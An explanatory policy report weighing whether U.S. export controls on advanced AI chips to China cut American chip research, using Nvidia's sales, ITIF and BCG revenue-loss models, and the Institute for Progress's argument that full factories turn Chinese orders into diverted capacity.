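# Do chip export controls reduce U.S. innovation when chip factories are already full?

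## The controls, the chip industry and the question

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced computer chips to China, citing national security. It uses export controls, which are rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Most of the debate is about whether the controls slow China's progress in artificial intelligence or spur it to build its own chip industry. People also debate whether the controls harm the United States. American chip firms pay for research mainly out of sales, so fewer sales to China may mean less American research. But if factories are already making as many chips as they can, research need not fall, because the chips that China does not get go to other customers who were waiting for them.

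### Who makes an AI chip

The chips in dispute are AI accelerators, which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. An accelerator is sold as one package containing several pieces of silicon. A logic chip in the middle does the computing, and stacks of memory chips beside it store data. Manufacturers make these stacks from dies (single pieces of silicon) of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Stacked and placed next to the logic chip, the DRAM is called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and it supplies data to the logic chip much faster than ordinary DRAM can.

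No company makes all of this alone. Nvidia, the Californian firm that dominates the market, designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names these suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea act as foundries, firms that make chips to other firms' designs. They produce the wafers, the silicon discs that become chips. Samsung also supplies memory, as do SK Hynix of South Korea and the American firm Micron. Advanced packaging then combines the logic die and the HBM into one product. For this step, Nvidia relies on CoWoS, TSMC's main version of the process. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron do the final assembly and testing.

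The American part of the work is therefore mostly design. Nvidia's rival AMD is also American, as are Broadcom and the cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) that design AI chips for their own data centres. Of Nvidia's three memory suppliers, only Micron is American, and the leading foundry and packager is Taiwanese.

Each of these firms does its own research because each sells a different product and has its own rivals. At Nvidia, about 31,000 of 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the start of 2026. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) shows some of what that research produced, tracing the company's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator it sells) from the mid-2000s to 2025. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI. In 2024 it split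 its main processor across more than one die because single dies had grown almost as large as factory equipment can print. The same history shows how much a designer relies on its suppliers' research. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs began using HBM in 2016, and recent ones depend on a TSMC manufacturing process tailored to them.

A Chinese order for an Nvidia accelerator thus helps pay for research in several countries, though very unequally. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of every $100 customers paid, Nvidia kept about $75 for research, other expenses and profit. Most of the other $25 went to the foundry, the memory makers, the packager and the assemblers.

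### The controls since 2022

The first Trump administration's chip export controls mostly targeted individual companies, including the telecommunications firm Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The controls became much broader on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted a whole class of technology for all of China. They cover advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for manufacturing chips, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later. The controls also apply to foreign factories that use American technology, so a Taiwanese foundry that uses American tools or software must follow them when it makes the chips they cover.

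The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best accelerators. Nvidia released versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which put them below the threshold. In October 2023 the Bureau closed that gap by judging chips on their total processing performance, a score that combines speed with numerical precision, and on how densely they pack that performance. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20, an H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory. In December 2024 the Bureau added China-wide controls on HBM and DRAM memory, which the Congressional Research Service notes affected South Korean firms operating in China.

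Nvidia did a large business in China with the H20 until 9 April 2025, when the U.S. government told it that this chip needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in that quarter before the requirement took effect, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase obligations. In August the government granted some H20 licences, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue. Nvidia took in only about $60 million under those licences.

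Policy loosened further in December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a stronger version of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications for the H200 and comparable chips. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not take supply or foundry capacity from American customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

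The Bureau approved many AI chips for export to China, but hardly any were delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approved chips were H200s and AMD's similar MI325X, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

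Few H200s have reached China despite the licences. In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May none had arrived. In July the department's Jeffrey Kessler spoke of "very few shipments", the South China Morning Post reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. In its November forecast, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

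The Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's data-centre products, and Nvidia states in its *2026 Annual Report* that it cannot offer a competitive product that both the U.S. and Chinese governments will approve. American export controls therefore don't account for all of the missing sales in 2026.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes how they rented computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore, whose operators could buy advanced chips without a licence. Nvidia still made those sales, so it probably lost less Chinese demand to the controls than the wording of the rules suggests.

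The rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance. That is roughly 570 chips at 21,000 points each, the ceiling the January rule set for a single chip. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, and foundries face tighter limits on making advanced chips for designers without approved status, including Chinese ones. The rule also formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

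### What counts as American innovation

For this question, innovation means new or better chips, new or better ways of making them, and new things that other firms do with them, counting only work by American firms. A control reduces innovation if these firms innovate less than they would have without it. Growth alone doesn't show whether a control has reduced innovation, because Nvidia could double its research and still do less than it would have done with Chinese customers.

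Researchers can't measure innovation directly, so they use stand-ins. The most convenient is research spending, the amount a firm reports spending on research and development. Andreas Schumacher uses it in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of 30 chip companies for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Companies publish the figure regularly, so it is easy to compare before and after a rule. But it measures spending rather than results. It rises when engineers' pay rises, and it counts a failed project as much as a successful one of the same cost. It also leaves out capital spending, the money spent on factories and equipment, even though foundries and memory makers learn a lot by building and running new production lines.

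Schumacher also uses patents, which are closer to a result. Patents are published about 18 months after filing, so the study has no patent figures for the period after October 2022. A simple count also weights trivial and important inventions equally, and it misses anything firms keep secret. Nvidia, for example, relies on trade secrets as well as patents to protect its technology.

Innovation can also be measured by how fast products improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. The result depends heavily on the measure used, since a popular estimate that mixes 16-bit speeds with those of less precise 4-bit arithmetic gives nearly twice the rate of progress. Product data also lag, because a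 chip on sale today comes from research done in earlier years. Some of the gains in Nvidia's products come from advances that TSMC and the memory makers paid for, so the data don't measure Nvidia's innovation alone.

None of the three measures covers firms that use chips, such as AI laboratories and cloud companies. Their innovation is the hardest to measure and may well be the largest part of the total. It can also move in the opposite direction from innovation at the chip firms. Without controls, for example, Chinese buyers might outbid American laboratories for some accelerators. This is diversion, the use of chips or production inputs to fill Chinese orders when they would otherwise have served U.S. customers. A control that prevents diversion might leave Nvidia with somewhat less money for research but American AI researchers with more chips. A study of Nvidia's accounts would show only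 the loss.

### The short run and the long run

How much a lost sale matters depends on how long firms have to adjust. In the short run, the foundry has a fixed number of machines and the memory makers have a fixed number of production lines. The industry is at full capacity when any one necessary input is completely booked, so that one more order displaces another. For example, if packaging is full, spare capacity on the wafer lines will not yield any more accelerators. In the long run, firms can build more factories, and how many they build depends on the orders they expect.

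No fixed date separates the two, and the industry's contracts already cover both. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity stood at $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year agreements to buy memory. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of the commitments fall in the fiscal year ending in January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, and the rest later. A memory maker can plan new production lines around an order like that, but it could not do so for a customer who might lose a licence next quarter.

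Critics of the controls argue that losing Chinese customers deprives American firms of revenue they need for research. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make this argument in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Others object that when factories are already full, the controls don't reduce output, and Chinese demand affects only the price of chips and who gets them. Critics can accept this for the short run and still argue that, over several years, both research and factory building depend on the size of the market firms expect to serve.

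## The case that losing Chinese customers cuts American research

Critics of the controls point out that a chip company spends heavily on design and machinery before it sells a single chip, and then makes each chip fairly cheaply. The more chips it sells, the more thinly it can spread the upfront costs. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument in 2023 in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*. He cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process costs about $540 million, against $175 million for the older 10-nanometre process, and that building the factory module costs $5.4 billion, against $1.7 billion.

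### Fixed costs and the death spiral

Atkinson imagines a firm that spends $400,000 up front and then $10,000 on each unit. Its average cost is $15,333 a unit if it sells 75 units and $14,000 if it sells 100. At a price of $14,500, it loses $62,500 on 75 units and earns $50,000 on 100. (ITIF prints the price as $14,450, but its profit figures fit $14,500.) The firm breaks even at about 89 units, or at 250 if it also has to put 20% of its revenue into new research. An export control can therefore push a profitable firm into loss by taking away a quarter of its sales.

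Nvidia keeps about $75 of every $100 of sales after production costs, while the imaginary firm keeps $31, so Nvidia loses more profit per dollar of lost sales. But the imaginary firm is close to breaking even, whereas Nvidia made an operating profit of $21.6 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025, even after a large write-off on chips it could no longer sell to China. A company that profitable could lose a lot of sales and still pay for its research if its managers chose to.

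Atkinson is more worried about the effect of lost sales over several generations of chips. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* describes a "death spiral" in which a firm with less revenue spends less on research, makes worse chips, sells fewer of them, and loses more revenue. China accounted for around a third of the world chip market in 2023, whereas banning chip exports to Russia meant giving up less than 1%. American firms would also lose the feedback from Chinese customers that helps them improve their products, and their competitors would gain it. On this view, the sales American firms lose in China would give Chinese firms more money for research.

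ITIF gives the example of Huawei, which began using its own 7-nanometre phone chip after losing access to American suppliers. By one estimate, this cost Qualcomm, the American phone-chip designer, $11.8 billion in sales in 2024.

Atkinson supports some restrictions on China. ITIF's article distinguishes chips from the manufacturing equipment that China cannot copy soon, and it accepts controls on the equipment. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) call for many measures to slow China's progress. He objects to giving up sales that pay for American research when China will find the chips elsewhere or learn to make them.

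How bad the spiral gets depends on how strongly sales respond to research, which Atkinson does not estimate. Suppose a firm permanently loses 10% of its sales and cuts research by the same 10%. If every 10% cut in research lowers the next generation's sales by 5%, the shortfall grows to 15%, then 17.5%, and levels off at 20%, leaving the firm smaller but stable. If every 10% cut lowers sales by 10%, the shortfall grows by ten points with each generation until the firm fails, and only this second case is a death spiral. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* makes the same argument about scale, but treats the spiral as a worst case and notes that the affected firms' capital spending had stayed stable.

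### What Nvidia lost in 2025

Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case of a control costing an American firm money. After the April 2025 licence requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, which cut its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next, bringing forgone sales to about $10.5 billion in under six months, in addition to the charge.

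The size of the loss depends on the baseline. The $8 billion is Nvidia's estimate of what it would have sold without the new requirement. Axios' *Nvidia has a China problem* (2025) reported a $4 billion reduction in H20 sales when the results came out in August, close to the $4.6 billion Nvidia had sold the quarter before. The larger figure is the better measure of what the control cost, but it relies on Nvidia's own forecast of its orders.

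Nvidia could not easily sell the chips to other customers, because it had designed the H20 mainly for China and buyers elsewhere could get better accelerators. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold some of the stock outside China in the following quarter, for a benefit of $180 million. A sudden control can therefore waste chips even when overall demand for accelerators is very strong. But this loss happens only once, because Nvidia can stop ordering H20s and use its suppliers' capacity for other chips.

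Nvidia's executives were more concerned about future sales. Colette Kress, then its finance chief and now its interim chief executive, told investors in May 2025 that the Chinese market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion, and that losing it would hurt Nvidia and help its foreign competitors, according to Computer Weekly. The Stack's *NVIDIA's Huang comes out swinging on US' China export controls* reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, thought the contest was over whose technology the world's AI would run on. He said that the controls were driving half of the world's AI talent to America's rivals and that protecting Chinese chip makers from American competition would make them stronger abroad.

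The $50 billion is a forecast for the whole market, including sales by Chinese and other rivals. It still shows how much seemed to be at stake in 2025, when Nvidia's revenue was about $44 billion a quarter and it spent about 9% of that on research. At that rate, $50 billion a year of extra sales would correspond to about $4.5 billion a year of extra research spending, slightly more than Nvidia then spent in three months. By the quarter ending in October 2026, its revenue had reached $115.8 billion without China, so the same $50 billion would now add about a ninth to its annual sales.

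### The ITIF model

Trelysa Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report for ITIF, estimates this effect for the whole American chip industry. Her main scenario, in which American firms lose the entire Chinese market for both older and advanced chips, is much more drastic than the present controls. She then scales the result down for three milder scenarios.

She starts with 2024, when companies worldwide sold $630.5 billion of chips. China bought 24% of them, or $151.3 billion, and American firms supplied 50.7% of that, earning about $77 billion. Under full decoupling, American firms lose all of this revenue in the first year. In the other scenarios, they lose half, a quarter or a tenth of it. The one-tenth scenario represents the Entity List, the U.S. government's list of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence.

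Long estimates the lost research spending by multiplying the lost sales by 17.7%, the share of revenue that she says American chip firms spent on research in 2024. She estimates the lost jobs by dividing the lost sales by the industry's revenue per employee, about $920,000. She then multiplies the lost jobs by 5.7 to count the jobs elsewhere in the economy that depend on them, which adds almost 500,000 lost jobs under full decoupling.

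| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | First-year loss of sales | Loss of research spending | Chip industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | about $14 billion | over 80,000 |
| Half | 50% | $38.4 billion | about $7 billion | over 40,000 |
| Quarter | 25% | $19.2 billion | about $3 billion | about 20,000 |
| Entity List | 10% | $7.7 billion | about $1 billion | over 8,000 |

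Foreign firms pick up all the sales that American firms lose. Under full decoupling, about $21 billion goes to firms in South Korea, $15 billion to the EU, $14 billion to Taiwan, $12 billion to Japan, only $9 billion to mainland China, and $5 billion to other countries. Long gets these figures by taking each country's share of world sales for a type of chip, excluding the United States, and scaling up the remaining shares to total 100%.

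The split between countries is rough because Long assumes that American firms hold the same 50.7% of the Chinese market for every type of chip, though she acknowledges that the share varies. In her own report, American firms have only 25% of world memory sales and 65% of logic sales. If they also had 25% of China's memory market, they would lose about $10 billion of memory sales there instead of $20 billion. South Korean firms would then gain about $8 billion in memory sales, half the model's figure. The total of $77 billion would not change, because American firms would lose more sales of other types of chip.

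Long also projects the losses forward. American firms would lose $84 billion of Chinese sales after five years and $91 billion after ten, and would spend $15 billion and $17 billion less on research. ITIF's appendix shows that she increases the first-year loss by about 1.7% a year, the recent growth rate of American sales to China. She projects that American chip firms' total revenue will grow faster than that, so the loss falls from 24% of their revenue in the first year to about 17.5% in the tenth. Her model leaves out the death spiral, because it assumes that the research firms give up in the first year does not make their chips worse in the tenth, and that they keep selling to the rest of the world as before. The projection is therefore no evidence for a death spiral, and would be too optimistic if one occurred.

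### An earlier forecast

Boston Consulting Group's (BCG's) *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020) made a similar forecast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, commissioned the study. If the United States kept its existing restrictions on Huawei and other listed companies, American firms would lose 16% of their revenue, and their share of the world market would fall from 48% to 40%. If the two countries' technology industries separated completely, the firms would lose 37% of their revenue, and their share would fall to about 30%. BCG expected these losses over three to five years.

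Much of the loss in the milder scenario came from design-out, in which customers replace American parts so that they no longer depend on them. BCG thought that even Chinese companies free to buy American chips would start looking for other suppliers, for fear of being added to the list next.

BCG then estimated that if firms kept spending the same share of revenue on research, they would cut that spending by 13% in the milder scenario and 30% in the harsher one. If they also tried to protect their shareholders' returns, they might cut it by 25% and 60%, respectively. The cuts would make them lose more of the market, in what BCG called a "downward spiral".

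Actual policy fell between the two scenarios. The October 2022 rules went well beyond a list of companies, but American firms could still sell China most kinds of chips. On BCG's reasoning, the American share of the world market should have fallen between 30% and 40%. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that it instead rose to 53.4% in 2025, the highest since 1984. American firms sold $425 billion of chips that year, up from $226 billion in 2018, and spent a record $76.8 billion on research.

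BCG did not foresee the AI boom, which created enormous demand for American chips outside China. American firms have grown much larger while their access to China was shrinking. This growth doesn't prove that the controls cost them nothing, since they might have sold still more with full access to China. But it is strong evidence against the claim that they need the whole Chinese market to reach the scale on which their research depends.

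### Whether research follows revenue

BCG and Long both assume that firms spend a fixed share of revenue on research. In Long's main scenario, revenue falls by 24%, so research spending does as well. She calls this conservative, arguing that firms usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue declines.

The industry's own figures, however, suggest that research spending does not closely follow sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) describes research spending as consistently high "regardless of cycles in annual sales". When sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, firms did not cut research nearly as fast, so research spending rose as a share of revenue. That share fell when sales grew unexpectedly quickly in 2020 and 2021. Companies plan research years ahead and do not want to lose engineers they will need when sales recover.

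Research spending also changed less than sales during the AI boom. The Factbook puts research at $70.0 billion in 2024, or 22% of American firms' sales. (Long uses $56.2 billion. The higher figure would raise her estimate of lost research to about $17 billion but leave the percentage fall unchanged.) In 2025 sales rose by about 34% and research by about 10%, so firms added roughly 6 cents of research for each extra dollar of sales. If they cut research at the same rate when sales fell, losing $77 billion of sales would reduce research by about $5 billion in the first year, rather than the $14 billion implied by a fixed ratio. One boom year is a weak basis for a forecast, and firms may still be hiring to catch up with their sales, but it shows that the fixed ratio can be far off over a year.

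The ratio has more support over longer periods. BCG points to Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, the North American companies that led the market for telecommunications equipment in 2000. Their combined revenue fell by 45% in the five years after the dot-com bubble burst. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their research budgets fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion, just as mobile networks were moving to new standards. These companies lost sales because of a slump rather than an export control, but their case shows that firms will cut research roughly in proportion to revenue if the lost revenue does not return. Long's ratio is therefore least reliable in the first year, the period for which she reports her headline figure, and more reliable for a lasting loss.

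The effect of lost Chinese sales on research also depends on how much spare money a firm has. In the quarter of the H20 write-off, Nvidia spent $4.0 billion on research and $14.1 billion on buying back its own shares. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in buybacks and dividends, Mint reports. Nvidia could make up for a large loss of Chinese revenue by buying back fewer shares, without cancelling any projects, but a smaller company with thin profits could not. Even a firm with enough money may drop a project if its managers expect too few customers for the result. Neither Long nor BCG models this separate effect of expected demand.

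### Who could fill the orders

Long's other main assumption is that foreign firms can make all the chips that American firms stop selling to China. She scales up the foreign firms' sales without checking whether they have enough factory capacity. BCG was more careful. It found that 27% of Chinese demand in 2018 was for products with no established supplier outside the United States, including advanced processors. It assumed that Chinese buyers could not replace American chips at all where American firms had more than 90% of the world market. It also warned that new suppliers would have to "ramp up capacity quickly".

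Long's assumption is plausible for many older types of chip. According to the Factbook, world sales of microcontrollers, the small processors that run cars and appliances, fell by about 22% in 2024. Sales of discretes, single components such as power transistors, fell by about 13%, and sales of analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, fell by about 2%. Factories that lose orders on this scale usually have idle machines, though falling sales can also reflect lower prices. Firms in many countries make these chips, mostly with older equipment, so if American firms left the Chinese market, European, Japanese or Chinese competitors could take over much of the business fairly soon.

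Even with optical chips, sensors and signal processors added, whose sales also fell in 2024, these older types make up less than a third of the loss in Long's model, about $24 billion of $77 billion. The current controls do not restrict most of these chips, so the assumption that factories have spare capacity holds best for sales that American firms have not lost.

The other $53 billion consists of logic chips, microprocessors and memory. In 2024, world sales rose by about 21% for logic chips, 20% for microprocessors and 79% for memory. These categories include many ordinary products, and part of the rise in memory sales came from recovering prices, so the figures do not show that every factory was full. But they give no reason to think foreign firms had tens of billions of dollars' worth of idle capacity.

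The assumption is least plausible for AI accelerators. Long uses one set of country shares for everything from microcontrollers to the most advanced processors. In Long's estimate, European firms pick up $6.8 billion of the lost logic sales because they already sell many logic chips, whether or not they could make an accelerator. A replacement for Nvidia would need advanced wafers, HBM and packaging, and would have to compete for them with Nvidia, which has committed $390 billion to supplies and capacity. Long also sets aside the foreign direct product rule, which extends the controls to foreign factories that use American technology. With that rule in force for advanced chips, a Taiwanese foundry cannot simply take over the orders that Nvidia has to refuse, so China's replacement accelerators have to come largely from Chinese factories.

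The model's estimate for memory depends on South Korean firms selling China another $16 billion of chips in the first year. Samsung and SK Hynix can do this and keep all their existing customers if they have idle production lines. If their lines are full, they have to turn away other customers to supply China, and Micron can sell those customers the memory it used to sell in China. The model leaves out this possibility and treats every dollar that American firms lose in China as a dollar they cannot earn elsewhere.

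## The objection that full factories leave no sales to lose

If the factories are full, Long's model overstates the loss, because Nvidia can sell the same chips, or others made with the same capacity, to other customers. Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at CSIS, makes this argument in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. He says that since 2022 Nvidia has had many more willing customers than TSMC could make chips for, so any chips sold to China "would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere", especially in the United States.

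A ban leaves the number of chips sold roughly unchanged if the industry is at full capacity, the Chinese orders use the input that is fully booked, and other customers are waiting to take whatever those orders would have used. It can then hurt American chip firms only by lowering the price they get. For American innovation not to suffer, either chip firms must keep up their research at the lower price, or American users must do enough with the extra chips to make up for any lost research.

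Some supporters of the controls go too far when they say that, until Nvidia can meet all demand, every chip sold to China is one that America doesn't get. The customer who loses out may be in Europe or the Gulf, and the chip that isn't made may be a different model from the one exported.

### A market with 100,000 chips

Suppose the industry can make exactly 100,000 accelerators this year. At a price of P thousand dollars, American customers want 130 − P thousand chips and Chinese customers want 50 − P thousand. If the seller charges the price at which demand equals supply, then

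(130 − P) + (50 − P) = 100, so P = 40.

Suppose Americans buy 130 − P thousand chips when the price is P thousand dollars. At $40,000 a chip, they buy 90,000, Chinese customers buy 10,000, and the seller takes in $4 billion. If the government then bans sales to China, the seller has to cut the price to $30,000 to sell all 100,000 chips to Americans. The factories make as many chips as before, but revenue falls to $3 billion.

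The seller therefore loses $1 billion, a quarter of its revenue, even though it sells just as many chips. The loss is much larger than the $400 million that Chinese customers were paying, because the price falls on every chip. Americans save $10,000 on each of the 90,000 chips they would have bought anyway, which accounts for $900 million of the loss. The other $100 million is the difference between what Chinese customers paid for their 10,000 chips and what Americans now pay for them.

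Most of the seller's loss is therefore a saving for American customers. They also value the extra 10,000 chips at about $50 million more than they pay for them, so they gain $950 million in all. If the seller and all its suppliers were American, the country would lose only $50 million, before counting any effect on innovation. If foreign suppliers bore more than 5% of the lost revenue, the country would gain overall.

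A seller may also charge less than customers would pay and make them wait. Suppose it charges $30,000 a chip whether or not China can buy. Americans then want 100,000 chips and Chinese customers want 20,000, but the factories can make only 100,000. If the seller fills the same share of every order, Americans get about 83,000. A ban removes the queue, and the seller loses no revenue because it still sells 100,000 chips at the same price.

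| | Price | Chips for Americans | Chips for China | Unfilled orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, with China | $40,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | none | $4 billion |
| Market price, without China | $30,000 | 100,000 | none | none | $3 billion |
| Price held at $30,000, with China | $30,000 | about 83,000 | about 17,000 | 20,000 | $3 billion |
| Price held at $30,000, without China | $30,000 | 100,000 | none | none | $3 billion |

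Nvidia in 2026 looks more like the seller with a queue. In August, Huang told investors that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" than the 70% the company then forecast for the following year, according to The Next Web (2026). The November rule on foreign data centres roughly tested what happens when Chinese demand disappears. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia took the rule into account and still raised its growth forecast to 75%.

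Kress, who returned as finance chief when Nvidia reinstated Huang in late November, explained why at a conference on 1 December. Most of the big cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers told Nvidia that others wanted the computing power, according to the Taiwanese news report *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* (UDN). Even with 75% growth, customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply.

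This is a forecast for the year ending in January 2028, from a company with nervous shareholders. Smaller operators may have more trouble. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) mentions reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. If many of those chips reach the market at once, they will compete with Nvidia's new ones.

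A long wait doesn't prove a shortage either. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst whom Transformer cites, argued in 2025 that waits of several months might just be the normal time to fill an order for advanced GPUs. He also noted that strong demand for renting chips in the cloud doesn't show whether Nvidia can supply new ones. His doubt was reasonable then, but Kress's 2026 remarks were about the supply of new chips.

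While supply is fixed, Chinese demand either raises the price of chips for Americans or lengthens their wait, depending on how prices are set. A ban lowers the price or shortens the wait. It can raise prices for Americans only later, if it leads the industry to build less capacity. In the example, Americans would pay more than they did when competing with China only if capacity ended up below 90,000 chips instead of 100,000.

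### Who collects the scarcity rent

When buyers want more chips than factories can make, sellers earn extra profit, which economists call a scarcity rent. In the example with a market price, Chinese demand adds $1 billion to this rent. How much of that $1 billion could pay for American research depends on who collects it.

Nvidia collects the rent if the price of accelerators rises and its suppliers' prices don't. But Nvidia depends on TSMC and the memory makers, so they can raise their prices too. Some customers have offered TSMC double the usual price for scarce capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Memory makers negotiate prices 6 to 12 months ahead, so their share of the rent may grow only slowly.

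Nvidia's suppliers now appear to be taking a larger share of its revenue. The Business Times' *Nvidia boosts forecast while quashing idea of Huang's return* reports that the company expected a gross margin of about 71.5% for the quarter to January 2027, down from nearly 75%, and that its spending commitments had surged partly because memory had become more expensive. On expected sales of $130 billion, the fall in margin amounts to roughly $4 billion. Some of this may be the cost of starting up a new generation of products. Suppliers can also spend the money they receive on research but, except for Micron, would do so mainly abroad.

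If Nvidia and its suppliers all hold their prices down, the extra profit from scarcity goes to the customers who get chips first. IFP reports that the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although rental prices usually fall as chips age. A cloud company that bought its H200s before the increase earned more from the same chips. The increase is only a rough guide to scarcity, because rental prices also depend on how cloud companies compete.

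In China, some of the rent goes to middlemen, so it doesn't fund research at Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, a seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier and works out to over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia was reportedly asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per H200.

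Even the scarcity rent that Nvidia collects probably adds little to its research at the moment. If Nvidia spent 6 cents of each extra dollar on research, as American chip firms as a group did in 2025, the $1 billion in the example would add $60 million. A designer with less spare cash might spend a larger share of a scarcity rent on research, but it is also less able to charge one.

### When a Chinese order takes capacity from Americans

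IFP's report, published in March 2026, turns the objection into a test that officials could apply to a licence application. Newly made chips for China divert production from American customers under three conditions:

- the Chinese and American orders need at least one of the same inputs
- at least one of those shared inputs is scarce
- the input would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

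IFP applies the test by comparing the H200 with the B200, a newer and faster accelerator from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both use the same kind of HBM stack, eight dies high, so Nvidia can divert stacks from one product to the other without asking a supplier to change anything. Their other inputs overlap less. TSMC makes the two logic chips with slightly different processes, and the H200 uses an older version of CoWoS packaging. But TSMC's advanced processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, so it can convert production lines over time. IFP therefore expects a short production run of H200s to affect mainly chips that use the same memory, and a long one to affect many more.

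To show that capacity is scarce, IFP cites statements by TSMC and the memory makers that customers had already booked most of their 2026 capacity. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China early in 2026. IFP's best evidence that Americans would have used the inputs is that in March, while waiting for the Chinese government to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly switched capacity from H200s to its next generation, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand. The United States also has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. IFP concludes that new H200s for China would "almost certainly" use capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

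It then estimates how much Americans would lose. An H200 has six HBM stacks and a B200 has eight, so 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, a B200 can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. For each H200 exported, the forgone computing power is therefore

0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second,

or 1.7 times what China gains. The same method gives a loss of nearly 2 times for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times for Microsoft's Maia 200, though some of these chips use a slightly different number format.

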